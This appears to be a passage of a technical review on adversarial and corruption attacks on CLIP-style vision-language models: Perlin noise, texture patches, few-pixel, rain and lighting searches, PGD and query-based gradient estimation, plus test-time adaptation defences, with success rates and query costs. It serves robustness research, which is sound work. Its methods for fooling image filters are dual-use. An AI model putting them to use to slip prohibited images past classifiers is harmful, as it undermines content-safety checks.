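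Effective patterns also worked across networks. One Perlin pattern produced error rates of 86.7% on VGG-19, 73.2% on Inception v3 and 45.9% on the adversarially trained network. Training against gradient attacks gave that last network only partial protection against these textures.

With feedback, an attacker can choose the settings separately for each image. The researchers used Bayesian optimisation, which fits a statistical model to the results so far, predicts how well untried settings would work, and queries the most promising one. This takes class probabilities, while trying settings at random takes only labels. These results are for Perlin noise on images that Inception v3 classified correctly when clean:

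| Search | Query limit | Average queries per success | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random settings | 1,000 | 36.3 | 91.6% |
| Bayesian optimisation | 100 | 7.0 | 91.6% |
| Bayesian optimisation | 1,000 | 8.4 | 92.8% |

The search used fewer queries than random settings but fooled hardly any more images. The reduction in queries is probably also smaller than the fivefold improvement the paper reports. Co and colleagues estimated the average number of queries for random settings by dividing the number of patterns by the number that worked on each image. If only one pattern in 1,000 works, this gives 1,000 queries, but an attacker trying the patterns in random order would find it after about 500 on average. The estimate can be up to twice the true average, so random search would still need at least 18 queries.

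Increasing the query limit from 100 to 1,000 raised the success rate by only 1.2 points, so the family of patterns seems to restrict success more than the search does. For comparison, an attack that estimated gradients from queries reached 96.9% with a limit of 10,000 queries.

An attacker can also search for a noise pattern on one set of images and then apply it to others. The researchers tuned a single Perlin pattern on 50 images, using only the model's output labels, and then added it to 5,000 new images. The error rate was 71.4%, about 14 points higher than with the median random pattern. The search converged within 100 rounds, or 5,000 queries, and applying the pattern to new images required no further queries.

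*On Procedural Adversarial Noise Attack And Defense* (Yan, Deng and colleagues, 2021) describes attacks that need no queries. They use Simplex noise, a refinement of Perlin noise, and Worley noise, which shades each pixel by its distance from the nearest of a set of random points. The paper reports stronger attacks than with Perlin noise, with pixel changes limited to about 12 levels in its examples.

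Both studies targeted convolutional networks. Their success rates may not carry over to CLIP, especially to versions with a vision transformer, but the patterns would be easy to test on it.

### Texture patches

Other attackers drastically change a small part of the image and search for the best place to do it. In *PatchAttack*, Yang, Kortylewski and colleagues (2020) built a library of 30 textures for each ImageNet class and pasted small squares of them onto photos. They chose each square's position and texture using reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which choices earn a reward. The reward came from the attacked model's class scores.

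On a ResNet-50 with a clean accuracy of 72.8%, three versions of the attack with a limit of 10,000 queries gave these results:

| Patches | Accuracy left | Image area covered | Average queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grey rectangles, random search | 0.4% | 18.1% | 10,000 |
| Grey rectangles, learned placement | 0.0% | 6.6% | 9,659 |
| Textured squares, learned placement | 0.3% | 3.1% | 983 |

Texture mattered even more for targeted attacks. With textured squares covering about 10% of the image, the network classified images as the attacker's target class 99.7% of the time, after 8,643 queries on average. Plain coloured rectangles succeeded only 25.9% of the time, even though they covered more of the image. A plain rectangle can hide evidence for the correct class but adds little evidence for the target class.

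A network trained to rely more on shape than texture did no better. Its accuracy fell from 73.7% to 0.2% when about 3% of the image was covered.

### A few pixels on CLIP

In *Sparse vs Contiguous Adversarial Pixel Perturbations in Multimodal Models*, Botocan, Meier and Dolamic (2024) attacked CLIP's ViT-B/32 and three other contrastive models by changing 4, 9 or 16 pixels. The attacker needs class probabilities and up to 30,000 queries per image. The search maintains 300 candidate sets of pixel positions and colours. For 100 rounds, it combines them into new candidates and keeps the best.

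The researchers made CLIP predict a chosen wrong class on 50% of images by changing 4 separate pixels, and on 68% by changing 16. The success rate was about ten percentage points higher when any wrong class counted as a success. Sixteen pixels are 0.03% of the image, whereas the mildest salt-and-pepper noise in ImageNet-C affects 3% of the colour values.

ALIGN, with its convolutional encoder, was more vulnerable to pixels in a block. A 4×4 block produced a wrong label on 99% of images. Random blocks with the same 30,000-query budget succeeded on 85%, so most of that success came from the number of tries. This is weak evidence of how well blind attacks work. If all images were equally vulnerable, an 85% success rate over 30,000 tries would mean a single random block works about six times in 100,000.

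The researchers conclude that multimodal models are more vulnerable than conventional classifiers, since the best targeted attack on a ResNet-50 succeeded at most 45% of the time. They attacked only 100 correctly classified images per model. CLIP's clean accuracy was 56%, compared with 81% for the ResNet-50, so CLIP may have been closer to an error even on the images it got right.

They also changed the pixels after resizing, so an attacker with a large photo would have to shrink it first.

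### Rain, light and wrinkles

An attacker can also search over the settings of weather and lighting effects. In *A Semantic Decoupling–Based Two-Stage Rainy-Day Attack for Revealing Weather Robustness Deficiencies*, Hu, Chen and colleagues (2026) first blend an ordinary, fixed rain overlay into the photo and adjust its opacity between 2% and 70%. They then search over the brightness, density, length, width, direction and blur of the drops, along with several patches of light. The attacker needs the similarity scores between the image and the class descriptions. The paper doesn't give the total number of queries.

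Liu, Ruan and colleagues (2025), in *When Lighting Deceives*, had earlier searched over the position, brightness and radius of three light sources, using an image generator to relight each photo. They tested 20 candidates per round for up to 200 rounds, or at most 4,000 candidates per image. Hu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *When Surfaces Lie*, distorted and shaded photos to look as if they were printed on wrinkled cloth, using up to 350 evaluations per image.

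All three studies used 300 photos from the COCO dataset and the same four contrastive models. The table gives accuracy, with results for random settings where available:

| Model | Clean | Light: random; searched | Wrinkles: random; searched | Rain: searched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCLIP ViT-B/16 | 97% | 71%; 46% | 52%; 43% | 35% |
| Meta-CLIP ViT-L/14 | 98% | 81%; 64% | 68%; 58% | 42% |
| EVA-CLIP ViT-G/14 | 98% | 93%; 84% | 75%; 66% | 58% |
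| OpenAI CLIP ViT-L/14 | 93% | 67%; 51% | 53%; 42% | 54% |

Random wrinkles caused 72% to 83% of the accuracy loss that the search achieved. None of the allowed wrinkle settings were mild, since the darkest parts of a wrinkled photo kept only 40% to 80% of their brightness. Random lighting settings caused 36% to 62% of the loss that the search achieved for lighting.

Random lighting reduced OpenCLIP's accuracy by 27% of its clean value. If each random draw had a 27% chance of fooling the model on any image, three draws would fool it on 61% of images. The search tried up to 4,000 candidates and fooled it on only about 53%. Images must therefore differ in how vulnerable they are, with many close to immune to any lighting within the allowed range, though penalties for unnatural-looking results may also have limited the search.

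The first stage of the rain attack adjusted only the opacity of a fixed rain layer. Under penalties that discouraged heavy rain, it succeeded on at most 12.7% of images against Meta-CLIP. Searching over the raindrops and lighting as well raised the final success rate to as much as 57.7%. When Hu and colleagues removed the multi-scale raindrops, the attack lowered OpenCLIP's accuracy by 12 points instead of 62. When they removed only the lighting, it lowered accuracy by 36 points.

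GPT-4o rated the naturalness of the lighting and wrinkle images on a four-point scale. Clean photos scored 3.65, images with searched lighting about 2.1, and images with searched wrinkles between 2.3 and 2.7. These ratings don't measure whether people would still recognise the objects.

### Corruption or optimised perturbation?

The more values an attacker tunes to a particular image and model, the less the result resembles a common corruption:

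| Change | Values tuned | Queries on the target image | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise or texture with preset settings | 0 | 0 | Plain corruption |
| Perlin noise tuned on other images | 4 | 0 | Plain corruption once fixed |
| Noise raised until the label changes | 1 | Tens | Corruption with tuned strength |
| Best of many noise draws | 0, but one sample selected | One per draw | Borderline |
| Perlin noise tuned per image | 4 | About 7 | Borderline |
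| Searched lighting | 12 | Up to 4,000 | Optimised |
| Searched wrinkles | About 17 | Up to 350 | Optimised |
| Searched rain | 7, plus the lights | Not reported | Optimised |
| Up to 8 texture patches | Up to 40 | About 1,000 | Optimised |
| 16 separate pixels | 80 | Up to 30,000 | Optimised |
| Boundary Attack | Every pixel value | Often tens of thousands | Optimised |

One way to settle borderline cases is to keep the settings, redraw all the random values and query the model again. If the redrawn versions fool the model about as often as before, the settings are responsible and the attack is still a corruption. If they usually fail, the attacker had selected a lucky sample. A noise pattern that was the only success in 100 draws would fail this test, even though it looks like any other noise and fools an unchanged, deterministic model every time the attacker uploads the same file.

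## Measurements inside the model: what corruption does to the image embedding

Researchers can compare the embeddings of many clean and corrupted images to learn how a corruption causes wrong labels, which the labels alone don't show. For example, they can tell whether noise scatters the embeddings at random or pushes them all towards the same place.

### Variance collapse

Bao, Deng and He (2025), in *Mint*, measured how far CLIP's image embeddings spread out and how much of that spread separates one class from another. Let $z_i$ be the embedding of image $i$, $\bar z$ the average over all images, and $\bar z_c$ the average over the $n_c$ images of class $c$. With $C$ classes, the variances are

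$$V_{\text{total}} = \frac{1}{C}\sum_{c}\frac{1}{n_c}\sum_{i \in c}\|z_i-\bar z\|^2$$

$$V_{\text{between}} = \frac{1}{C}\sum_{c}\|\bar z_c-\bar z\|^2, \qquad V_{\text{within}} = \frac{1}{C}\sum_{c}\frac{1}{n_c}\sum_{i \in c}\|z_i-\bar z_c\|^2$$

The total variance is the sum of the between-class and within-class variances. Classification should be easiest when the between-class variance is large and the within-class variance is small.

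They computed all three on CIFAR-100-C, for 15 corruption types at five severities plus the clean images, which makes 76 settings. For every type, both the between-class and the within-class variance fell as severity rose, which they call variance collapse. The embedding of a noisy dog image moves closer to those of other noisy dog images, but also to those of noisy lorry images.

Across the settings, between-class variance had a correlation of 0.98 with accuracy. They repeated the test on two other benchmarks:

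| Test set and model | Between-class | Within-class | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C, ViT-B/32 | 0.95 | 0.83 | 0.91 |
| CIFAR-100-C, ViT-B/16 | 0.98 | 0.86 | 0.94 |
| ImageNet-C, ViT-L/14 | 0.93 | 0.78 | 0.89 |

The 0.98 correlation is weaker evidence of a cause than it looks, because accuracy and variance both fall as corruption gets more severe. For example, the within-class column shows lower accuracy where classes were tighter, even though tighter classes should make classification easier. Still, between-class variance has the highest correlation with accuracy on all three benchmarks, which is some evidence that it matters more than the other measures.

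### Uniformity and entropy

Adachi and colleagues used two measures that need no labels. The entropy of the class probabilities, $-\sum_c p_c \log p_c$, is 0 when the model puts all its probability on one class and 6.9 when it spreads it evenly over 1,000. The uniformity loss is the average of $\exp(-\|z_1-z_2\|^2)$ over pairs of images, and it reaches 1 when all embeddings coincide. They also measured the distance between the image embeddings and the text embeddings, taken as two groups. These are results for their LAION-trained ViT-B/16 on ImageNet, with corruptions at severity level 5:

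| Images | Entropy | Uniformity loss | Distance to text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.75 | 0.513 | 1.291 |
| Brightness | 1.06 | 0.601 | 1.293 |
| JPEG compression | 1.63 | 0.630 | 1.293 |
| Elastic distortion | 2.30 | 0.706 | 1.341 |
| Contrast | 3.25 | 0.744 | 1.337 |
| Shot noise | 3.67 | 0.839 | 1.296 |
| Impulse noise | 3.71 | 0.853 | 1.297 |
| Gaussian noise | 3.77 | 0.855 | 1.299 |

The three kinds of noise push the embeddings closest together. If all pairs of images were equally far apart, the uniformity loss of 0.513 for clean photos would mean a cosine similarity of 0.67 between any two of them. The loss of 0.855 for noisy photos would mean a similarity of 0.92.

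Noise also spreads the model's prediction over more classes. An entropy of 0.75 is equivalent to an even split between about two classes, and 3.77 to an even split among about 44. An operator could therefore flag many strongly corrupted images by their entropy, but this would also flag some unaltered photos that are hard for the model to classify.

The distance to the text embeddings hardly changed under noise, so the image embeddings didn't drift away from the text as a group.

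Crowding does not account for all errors. The model was less accurate under elastic distortion than under contrast changes (13% versus 18%), although elastic distortion crowded the embeddings less. Accuracy was only 33% on ImageNet-A, a collection of unaltered photos that classifiers often misclassify, even though its uniformity loss of 0.538 was close to that of ordinary clean photos.

### When does crowding cause errors?

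Bao and colleagues explain the collapse with a simplified model of two classes. Each image has four groups of features:

- class features $\mu$, which point one way for one class and the opposite way for the other
- $d_{\text{irr}}$ irrelevant features, such as the background
- a shift $s\delta$ that is the same for every corrupted image
- $d_{\text{noise}}$ random features of size $s$

Here $s$ is the severity. After scaling each embedding to length 1, they get

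$$V_{\text{between}} = \frac{\|\mu\|^2}{\|\mu\|^2 + d_{\text{irr}} + s^2(\|\delta\|^2 + d_{\text{noise}})}$$

$$V_{\text{within}} = \frac{d_{\text{irr}} + s^2 d_{\text{noise}}}{\|\mu\|^2 + d_{\text{irr}} + s^2(\|\delta\|^2 + d_{\text{noise}})}$$

With $\|\mu\|^2 = d_{\text{irr}} = 10$, $\|\delta\|^2 = 15$ and $d_{\text{noise}} = 5$, the between-class variance is 0.50, 0.25 and 0.10 at $s = 0$, 1 and 2, and the within-class variance is 0.50, 0.38 and 0.30. The class features are as strong as before, but they make up a smaller share of a vector whose length is fixed.

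In real embeddings, the within-class variance fell as severity increased, even for Gaussian noise. Without the shared shift, it would rise. So although the pixel noise is different for every image, much of its effect on the embedding seems to be the same across images.

The model explains the crowding better than it explains the errors. Suppose the text embeddings for dog and wolf lie in a plane at −20° and +20°, and each clean photo lies exactly on its own class's text embedding. The boundary is at 0°. Now let a corruption add the same vector of length 1 to every image embedding before scaling:

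- If the vector points at 0°, dogs move to −10° and wolves to +10°. The between-class variance falls by about three-quarters, and every label is still correct.
- If it points at 60°, dogs move to +20° and wolves to +40°. The between-class variance is the same as in the other case, but the model now labels every photo a wolf, and accuracy falls from 100% to 50%.

The errors come from the direction of the shift relative to the text embeddings. Crowding contributes by making the photos more vulnerable to other disturbances, since in the harmless case it leaves them 10° from the boundary instead of 20°. In the harmful case the two classes are still separate, so a boundary at 30° would classify every photo correctly.

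Real corruptions appear to favour some classes. *Panda* (2025) compares the distribution of CLIP's predictions with the true distribution of classes and finds that each type of corruption significantly increases the mismatch. According to *CAMA* (2026), Gaussian noise on CIFAR-10-C concentrates a ViT-B/16's predictions on one class, more so at higher severities. This could work against an attacker, because noise that pushes embeddings towards "prohibited" won't get a prohibited picture past a two-class filter, however much it lowers the model's benchmark accuracy.

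### Close in direction, different in class

A concept bottleneck model inserts a layer of human-readable properties between the embedding and the label, so a person can check which properties led to a prediction. *Concept Bottleneck Models in the Wild* tested three such models, all built on OpenAI's CLIP ViT-B/16. DCBM takes its concepts from clusters of image crops, while the label-free and post-hoc models use named concepts. The researchers fitted every part to clean images and then froze it.

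These are the results for photos of 200 bird species, averaged over ten corruptions at severity 5:

| Model | Top concept changed | Accuracy, clean | Accuracy, corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|
| DCBM | 100% | 76% | 16% |
| Label-free | 94% | 75% | 23% |
| Post-hoc | 89% | 78% | 29% |

The three models share an encoder, so the cosine similarity between the clean and corrupted embeddings averaged 0.73 for all of them. The paper concludes that corruption largely preserves the embedding's direction and that the damage shows mainly in the concepts.

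Corruption seems to change the embedding more than a cosine of 0.73 suggests. That cosine is an angle of 43°, and whether it is close depends on how similar the embeddings of different photos are. In Adachi and colleagues' model, the cosine between unrelated clean ImageNet photos was about 0.67, and bird photos are presumably more alike than that. A corrupted bird photo may therefore be hardly more similar to its own clean version than to a photo of another bird, though the comparison is rough because the two studies used different CLIP models.

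A small rotation of the image embedding can change the label when classes lie close together. For example, two bird species might have class embeddings at 0° and 10° in a plane, with a photo of the first species at 3°. If a corruption rotates the photo's embedding by 6° towards the second species, its cosine similarity to the clean embedding is still 0.995, but the label changes because the embedding is now 9° from the correct species and 1° from the wrong one. If the only other class were a lorry at 90°, the embedding would have to rotate by more than 42°, to a cosine similarity below 0.74, before the label changed.

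CLIP's embeddings here have 512 dimensions, so most of a change in an embedding's direction has no effect on the gap between two class scores, and the same is true of most of a random change to the pixels. A cosine similarity of 0.73 between the clean and corrupted embeddings means they are 0.73 apart. If the change is in a random direction and the two class sentences have a cosine similarity of 0.9, the gap between their scores typically changes by about 0.015. That is close to the 0.02 gap between dog and wolf in the clean-photo example at the start, and a photo of a bird has many more classes with scores close to the top one.

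The results by severity show how quickly the label-free model fails under noise:

| Severity | Gaussian noise: cosine; accuracy | Salt-and-pepper: $p$; cosine; accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 1; 75% | 0; 1; 75% |
| 1 | 0.89; 62% | 1%; 0.89; 57% |
| 2 | 0.85; 51% | 3%; 0.83; 44% |
| 3 | 0.78; 33% | 7%; 0.78; 37% |
| 4 | 0.69; 18% | 13%; 0.74; 31% |
| 5 | 0.60; 8% | 22%; 0.70; 22% |

Turning 1% of the pixels black or white reduced the model's accuracy by about a quarter, so an attacker who only needs the model to name the wrong species wouldn't have to ruin the image.

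A change of top concept is a much less serious failure than a change of label. Under the mildest Gaussian noise, DCBM's top concept changed in 87% of bird photos, but accuracy was still 57%, so at least 44% of the photos had a new top concept and the right label. There are hundreds of concepts and many near-ties for first place, so a small change is enough to reorder them.

To separate damage in the embedding from damage in the concept layer, one can compare these models with classifiers that have no such layer. The paper gives accuracy at severity 3 for zero-shot CLIP and for a linear classifier trained on the same embeddings:

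| Classifier | Birds: clean; corrupted; relative fall | ImageNet: clean; corrupted; relative fall |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot CLIP | 55.4%; 41.0%; 26% | 68.3%; 50.7%; 26% |
| Linear classifier | 81.4%; 59.1%; 27% | 79.7%; 56.7%; 29% |
| Post-hoc | 77.7%; 50.8%; 35% | 72.0%; 49.7%; 31% |
| Label-free | 75.1%; 39.7%; 47% | 75.5%; 53.2%; 30% |
| DCBM | 75.8%; 35.1%; 54% | 69.8%; 45.1%; 35% |

Most of the loss on ImageNet appears even without a concept layer, but on birds the concept layer makes the loss considerably larger, nearly doubling the relative fall for DCBM. DCBM computes its concept activations with a softmax over many almost equal scores, then divides each activation by its normal variation, which is so small that the division magnifies small shifts.

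### Repairs as tests of the explanation

If crowding causes the errors, spreading the embeddings out again should restore accuracy. Researchers can check this with test-time adaptation, which adjusts a model during use based only on the unlabelled images it receives.

The simplest method, TENT, adjusts the model to lower the entropy of its predictions. This makes the model more confident whether or not it is right, so it doesn't reliably improve accuracy. In tests by Maharana and colleagues, TENT raised a ViT-B/16's accuracy on brightened CIFAR-10 images from 84% to 92% but lowered it from 38% to 15% under Gaussian noise. *CAMA* finds that TENT worsens both the compression of the embeddings and the concentration on one class. In *Bridging CLIP with DINO* (2026), CLIP adapted with TENT makes most of its errors with over 95% confidence.

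Three other methods act on the spread of the embeddings:

- Mint increases the between-class variance, using the model's own predictions in place of true labels. It changes only the scaling and offset parameters in the image encoder's normalisation layers.
- BATCLIP, by Maharana and colleagues, pushes the average embeddings of the predicted classes apart, pulls each towards its text embedding and lowers entropy. It adjusts the normalisation layers of both encoders, about 0.044% of all parameters.
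- UnInfo, by Adachi and colleagues, lowers the uniformity loss and the entropy by training small add-on matrices in the image encoder. While predictions carry little information, it gives priority to spreading the embeddings out. It also penalises predictions that stray from those of a slowly updated copy of the model.

All the noise in this table is at severity 5. The last column gives the share of the accuracy lost to Gaussian noise that each method recovered:

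| Method and model | Test set | Gaussian: before; after | Impulse: before; after | Gaussian loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mint, ViT-B/32 | CIFAR-10-C | 35.5%; 59.0% | 43.2%; 54.2% | 45% |
| BATCLIP, ViT-B/16 | CIFAR-10-C | 37.9%; 61.1% | 54.4%; 65.8% | 44% |
| Mint, ViT-B/16 | CIFAR-100-C | 19.7%; 29.4% | 25.3%; 38.6% | 20% |
| BATCLIP, ViT-B/16 | CIFAR-100-C | 19.6%; 24.9% | 25.3%; 33.7% | 11% |
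| Mint, ViT-L/14 | ImageNet-C | 27.4%; 33.0% | 28.7%; 37.3% | 12% |
| BATCLIP, ViT-B/16 | ImageNet-C | 11.2%; 19.3% | 12.0%; 19.6% | 14% |
| UnInfo, LAION ViT-B/16 | ImageNet-C | 6.1%; 7.6% | 6.2%; 10.6% | 2% |

Mint and BATCLIP recover nearly half the loss with ten classes, but no method recovers more than about a seventh with 1,000 classes. UnInfo's gain under Gaussian noise is also smaller than the 3.5-point standard deviation across its three runs.

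The difference may arise partly because these methods learn from the model's own predictions. Bao and colleagues prove, for their simplified model, that a step of Mint always reduces the weight of the shared shift. The step is guaranteed to strengthen the class features only if the predictions depend more on those features than on the background and the random noise. That condition may not hold when a model gets nine in ten noisy images wrong.

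Maharana and colleagues also tested the parts of BATCLIP separately, which is more informative about the cause. These are averages over all 15 corruptions:

| What the method optimises | CIFAR-10-C | CIFAR-100-C | ImageNet-C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (zero-shot) | 61.2% | 35.8% | 24.5% |
| Entropy only | 60.7% | 38.2% | 24.0% |
| Match between images and text only | 61.2% | 36.6% | 22.8% |
| Distance between classes only | 73.2% | 41.4% | 30.1% |
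| All three | 73.9% | 42.1% | 30.7% |

Pushing the classes apart produced roughly 90% or more of the gain. Pulling images towards text did little by itself, which fits the finding that noise hardly changes the distance between the two groups.

### What a successful repair shows

The repairs show that noisy images still contain usable information about the class, because a slightly adjusted encoder extracts more of it from the same image. At least part of the failure therefore lies in how CLIP encodes the image, as one would expect when people can still recognise it. Adachi and colleagues argue that meaning cannot be recovered from embeddings once they have crowded together. That may be true of a given embedding, but an adjusted encoder can produce a more informative one.

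They are much weaker evidence that variance collapse is the cause. Separating classes tends to help a classifier whatever was wrong with it, and Mint raised accuracy on clean images too. Its gain on CIFAR-100 was 5.7 points on clean images and an average of 8.3 on corrupted ones. Some of Mint's gain also has nothing to do with the encoder. Mint combines seven prompt templates, which appears to add 1.7 to 3.3 points under Gaussian noise, and it gradually mixes the average image embedding of each predicted class into that class's text embedding. The mixing moves the boundary to suit the corrupted images, like the move to 30° in the dog and wolf example.

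UnInfo's results don't point to uniformity in particular either. When Adachi and colleagues replaced its entropy and uniformity terms with a single term that rewards confident, varied predictions, accuracy was 7.3% under Gaussian noise and 11.2% under impulse noise, about the same as with the full method.

The most plausible explanation is that noise adds a shared component to the embeddings, which crowds them together and favours some classes, and that the repairs work by countering both effects. To separate the two effects, one could subtract the average shift from the noisy embeddings without spreading them out, then measure how much accuracy recovers.

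### What adaptation needs from the incoming images

Adaptation learns from many images with the same corruption, but an attacker may send only one. UnInfo needs each batch to be a random sample of the incoming images, and Adachi and colleagues used batches of 64. BATCLIP used batches of 64 to 200 and restarted adaptation for each corruption.

Mint can process one image at a time because it keeps running averages from earlier ones. With single images, its average accuracy on CIFAR-10-C was 70.5%, compared with 71.0% in batches of 20. But under Gaussian noise on CIFAR-100-C, accuracy was 23.9% with single images and 31.4% in batches of 50. CLIP with the seven templates and no adaptation scored 22.9%, so Mint's gain was only 1.0 point with single images, compared with 8.5 points in batches. The first image can't benefit from the variance objective, because the running averages are then just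 that image's own embedding.

The usual test is also kind to these methods in presenting thousands of images with one corruption at one strength. *Local Margin Restoration for Test-Time Adaptation of Vision-Language Models* (2026) follows the same protocol, treating each corruption type as a separate stream. When Bao and colleagues mixed all 15 types, Mint's average gain shrank:

| Test set | One corruption at a time | All 15 mixed |
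|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C | +12.0 points | +6.9 points |
| CIFAR-100-C | +8.3 points | +4.0 points |
| ImageNet-C | +7.4 points | +5.6 points |

An attacker's upload would be part of an even less favourable mixture, because nearly all the other images would be clean. The running averages would then reflect clean images, so the adjustments would suit those. An attacker who could send many images might even steer the adjustments.

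The right settings also depend on the corruption, which the attacker chooses. On the CIFAR benchmarks, the method in *CAMA* gives one of its terms a weight of 1.6 for noise and 9.1 for weather. *What Drives Test-Time Adaptation for CLIP?* (2026) finds that adjusting normalisation layers works well for corruptions, but that the best approach changes with the kind of shift.

Some defences work on a single image by making several altered copies and averaging the most confident predictions. *Panda* points out that the copies still contain the corruption and that averaging can strengthen its influence. Bao and colleagues tested two such methods under Gaussian noise. Both raised accuracy on CIFAR-10-C from 36% to about 48%, but lowered it on ImageNet-C from 27% to 23% and 24%.

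A repair made before deployment doesn't depend on the incoming images. *Concept Bottleneck Models in the Wild* measures how far each concept's score moves under corruption, discards the least stable concepts and retrains the final classifier on clean images. Keeping a quarter of the concepts raised DCBM's accuracy on corrupted birds from 35.1% to 44.6% at severity 3 and lowered its accuracy on clean birds by half a point. Keeping a random quarter did worse than keeping the full set. The ranking held up when the researchers left out one corruption type at a time, so it should help somewhat against corruptions the defender didn't foresee. But the method repairs only the concept layer, and the simple linear classifier on the same embeddings still scored higher, at 59.1%.

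## Head-to-head comparison with gradient-based perturbations

Benchmark noise and gradient attacks both make CLIP fail, but the noise is usually much larger. A fair comparison starts with the same limit on how much each pixel value can change.

### Equal budgets

Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Spectral Rectification*, attacked two CLIP models with ten steps of PGD at ε = 1/255, so no value moved by more than one brightness level. They sorted 16 datasets into four groups:

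| Datasets | ViT-B/32: clean; attacked | ViT-L/14: clean; attacked |
|---|---|---|
| General objects | 76.7%; 4.0% | 83.7%; 4.0% |
| Fine-grained classes | 71.8%; 0.3% | 84.2%; 0.3% |
| Scenes | 38.8%; 0.4% | 45.3%; 0.2% |
| Specialised images | 35.9%; 6.6% | 46.8%; 0.3% |

The larger model lost at least as large a share of its accuracy as the smaller one in every group, even though larger models tend to withstand Gaussian noise better.

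Random noise of a similar size to a gradient-based perturbation has very little effect. In *Break the Visual Perception*, Wang, Cao and colleagues (2024) tested BLIP-2, which writes captions using a contrastive image encoder. They measured the CLIP score, the similarity between the original image and the caption, multiplied by 100. The score was 30.44 for clean images, 30.29 with "random tiny noise" and 20.32 after a gradient attack with a budget of 8/255.

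The average score could hide a few badly wrong captions, so they also checked captions from another chat model, Otter, by hand. Its captions were wrong for 8.9% of images with noise and 91.4% of attacked images. Some of the 8.9% are presumably mistakes Otter would also have made on the clean images.

Caption scores and classification accuracy are different measures, so these results don't provide a direct comparison with the PGD results above. Xing and colleagues provide one, using a single classifier (CLIP ViT-B/32) and the same 16 datasets for both kinds of change. Their noise moved each value by a random amount of up to 4/255:

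| Change | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet | EuroSAT (satellite images) | Average of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.12% | 59.69% | 42.59% | 61.51% |
| Random noise, up to 4/255 | 81.18% | 59.34% | 53.24% | 61.61% |
| PGD, 1/255 | 0.74% | 1.15% | 0.03% | 2.70% |
| PGD, 4/255 | 0.43% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.09% |

With a perturbation limit of 4/255, PGD eliminated nearly every correct answer, while noise left average accuracy unchanged. That average is slightly misleading, because noise raised accuracy by almost 11 points on the satellite image dataset and lowered it by about 0.6 points on average across the other 15 datasets.

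The comparison also holds in L2 norm. On a 224-pixel image, PGD at 1/255 makes a change with a norm of at most 1.5, while this random noise has a norm of about 3.5. The noise was more than twice as large but did almost no damage, as one would expect if most of a random change runs parallel to the decision boundary. Gaussian noise with σ = 0.1, between the first two severity levels of ImageNet-C, has a norm of about 39, at least 25 times that of the PGD change.

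### White-box, transfer and query attacks

An attacker who can't compute gradients on the target can still approximate them. For their robustness benchmark of CLIP, Wang and colleagues tested attacks at three levels of model access on 1,000 ImageNet images, all with a perturbation budget of 8/255. The white-box attacks included FGSM and the basic iterative method (BIM), which is essentially PGD without the random start. For the transfer attacks, they computed perturbations on a supervised ResNet-152 and applied them to the other models.

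The query attacks, NES and SPSA, estimate the gradient from class probabilities. In outline, the attacker draws $n$ random patterns $u_i$, adds and subtracts a little of each, and records how the loss changes:

$$\hat g = \frac{1}{2n\sigma}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big[L(x+\sigma u_i)-L(x-\sigma u_i)\big]\,u_i$$

NES and SPSA both estimate the gradient as a weighted sum of random noise patterns, with more weight on patterns that raised the loss. NES draws Gaussian patterns, and SPSA draws patterns of +1s and −1s. If the loss is close to linear, 1,000 pairs of queries give an estimate whose cosine similarity to the true gradient is about 0.08, which is low but 31 times the typical value for a single random pattern.

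The next table sets these attacks beside ImageNet-C noise, averaged over all five severity levels, for two of the same CLIP models:

| Change | What the attacker needs | CLIP ViT-B/32 | CLIP ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 63.4% | 59.9% |
| BIM from a ResNet-152, 8/255 | A substitute model | 62.8% | 54.3% |
| NES, 8/255 | Class probabilities | 41.0% | 30.5% |
| Gaussian noise, σ = 0.08 to 0.38 | Nothing | 37.2% | 19.6% |
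| Impulse noise, p = 3% to 27% | Nothing | 33.7% | 12.2% |
| FGSM, 8/255 | Weights | 10.2% | 5.9% |
| BIM, 8/255 | Weights | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Plain noise caused more errors than either NES or the transferred perturbations, but it was also much larger. A perturbation of up to 8/255 per pixel has an L2 norm of at most 12, while the mildest Gaussian noise has a norm of about 31 before clipping. The noise attacker compensates for knowing nothing about the model by changing the image more visibly. NES might also have done better with more iterations, since Wang and colleagues gave it only 12.

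They also searched for the smallest change that fooled each model. These are the median L∞ sizes, converted to brightness levels out of 255:

| Attack | CLIP ViT-B/32 | Supervised ViT-B/32 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepFool (white-box) | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| BIM (white-box) | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| NES (queries) | 2 | 23 |
| BIM, transferred from a ResNet-152 | 57 | 191 |

DeepFool repeatedly approximates the decision boundary as flat and moves the image to it. The median white-box perturbations for CLIP are smaller than one brightness level, so an ordinary image file couldn't store them, and an attacker has to change at least some values by a full level.

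The medians exaggerate CLIP's weakness relative to the supervised model. They seem to cover all 1,000 images and assign a distance of zero to those the model misclassified before the attack. The attack then has to flip only about 13 of every 100 images to reach the median for CLIP, compared with about 29 for the supervised model. The relative fall in accuracy is a better guide. NES reduced CLIP's accuracy by 35% of its clean value and the supervised model's by 9%, so CLIP still appears more vulnerable to query attacks.

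The distances also allow a check on whether the nearest decision boundary explains CLIP's errors under noise. A change of 0.2 levels has an L2 length of at most 0.31. An image that far from a single flat boundary would change class on about 7% of Gaussian noise draws, averaged over the five ImageNet-C strengths, and an image half as far away would do so on 19%. CLIP ViT-B/32 lost 41% of its accuracy. The estimate is crude because distances vary between images, but it suggests that other boundaries or a shift shared by all the embeddings also contribute to the errors.

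### Access and computing cost

PGD needs the image encoder's weights but not necessarily the service's list of classes. Nie and colleagues tested an attack that pushes an image's embedding as far as possible from its original position. At 4/255, it lowered the ImageNet accuracy of a CLIP ViT-B/16 from 63.9% to 0.1%. Keeping the class sentences secret therefore gives little protection if the service runs a public encoder.

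Computing a gradient-based attack takes little time. Nie and colleagues' defence takes three gradient steps on a suspicious image, which adds about 22 milliseconds on a consumer graphics card, or about 7 per step. At that speed, ten-step PGD would take less than a tenth of a second per image, and 100 steps would take about 0.7 seconds. Adding noise doesn't require a graphics card, but its main advantage is that the attacker doesn't need access to the model's gradients.

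### Visibility

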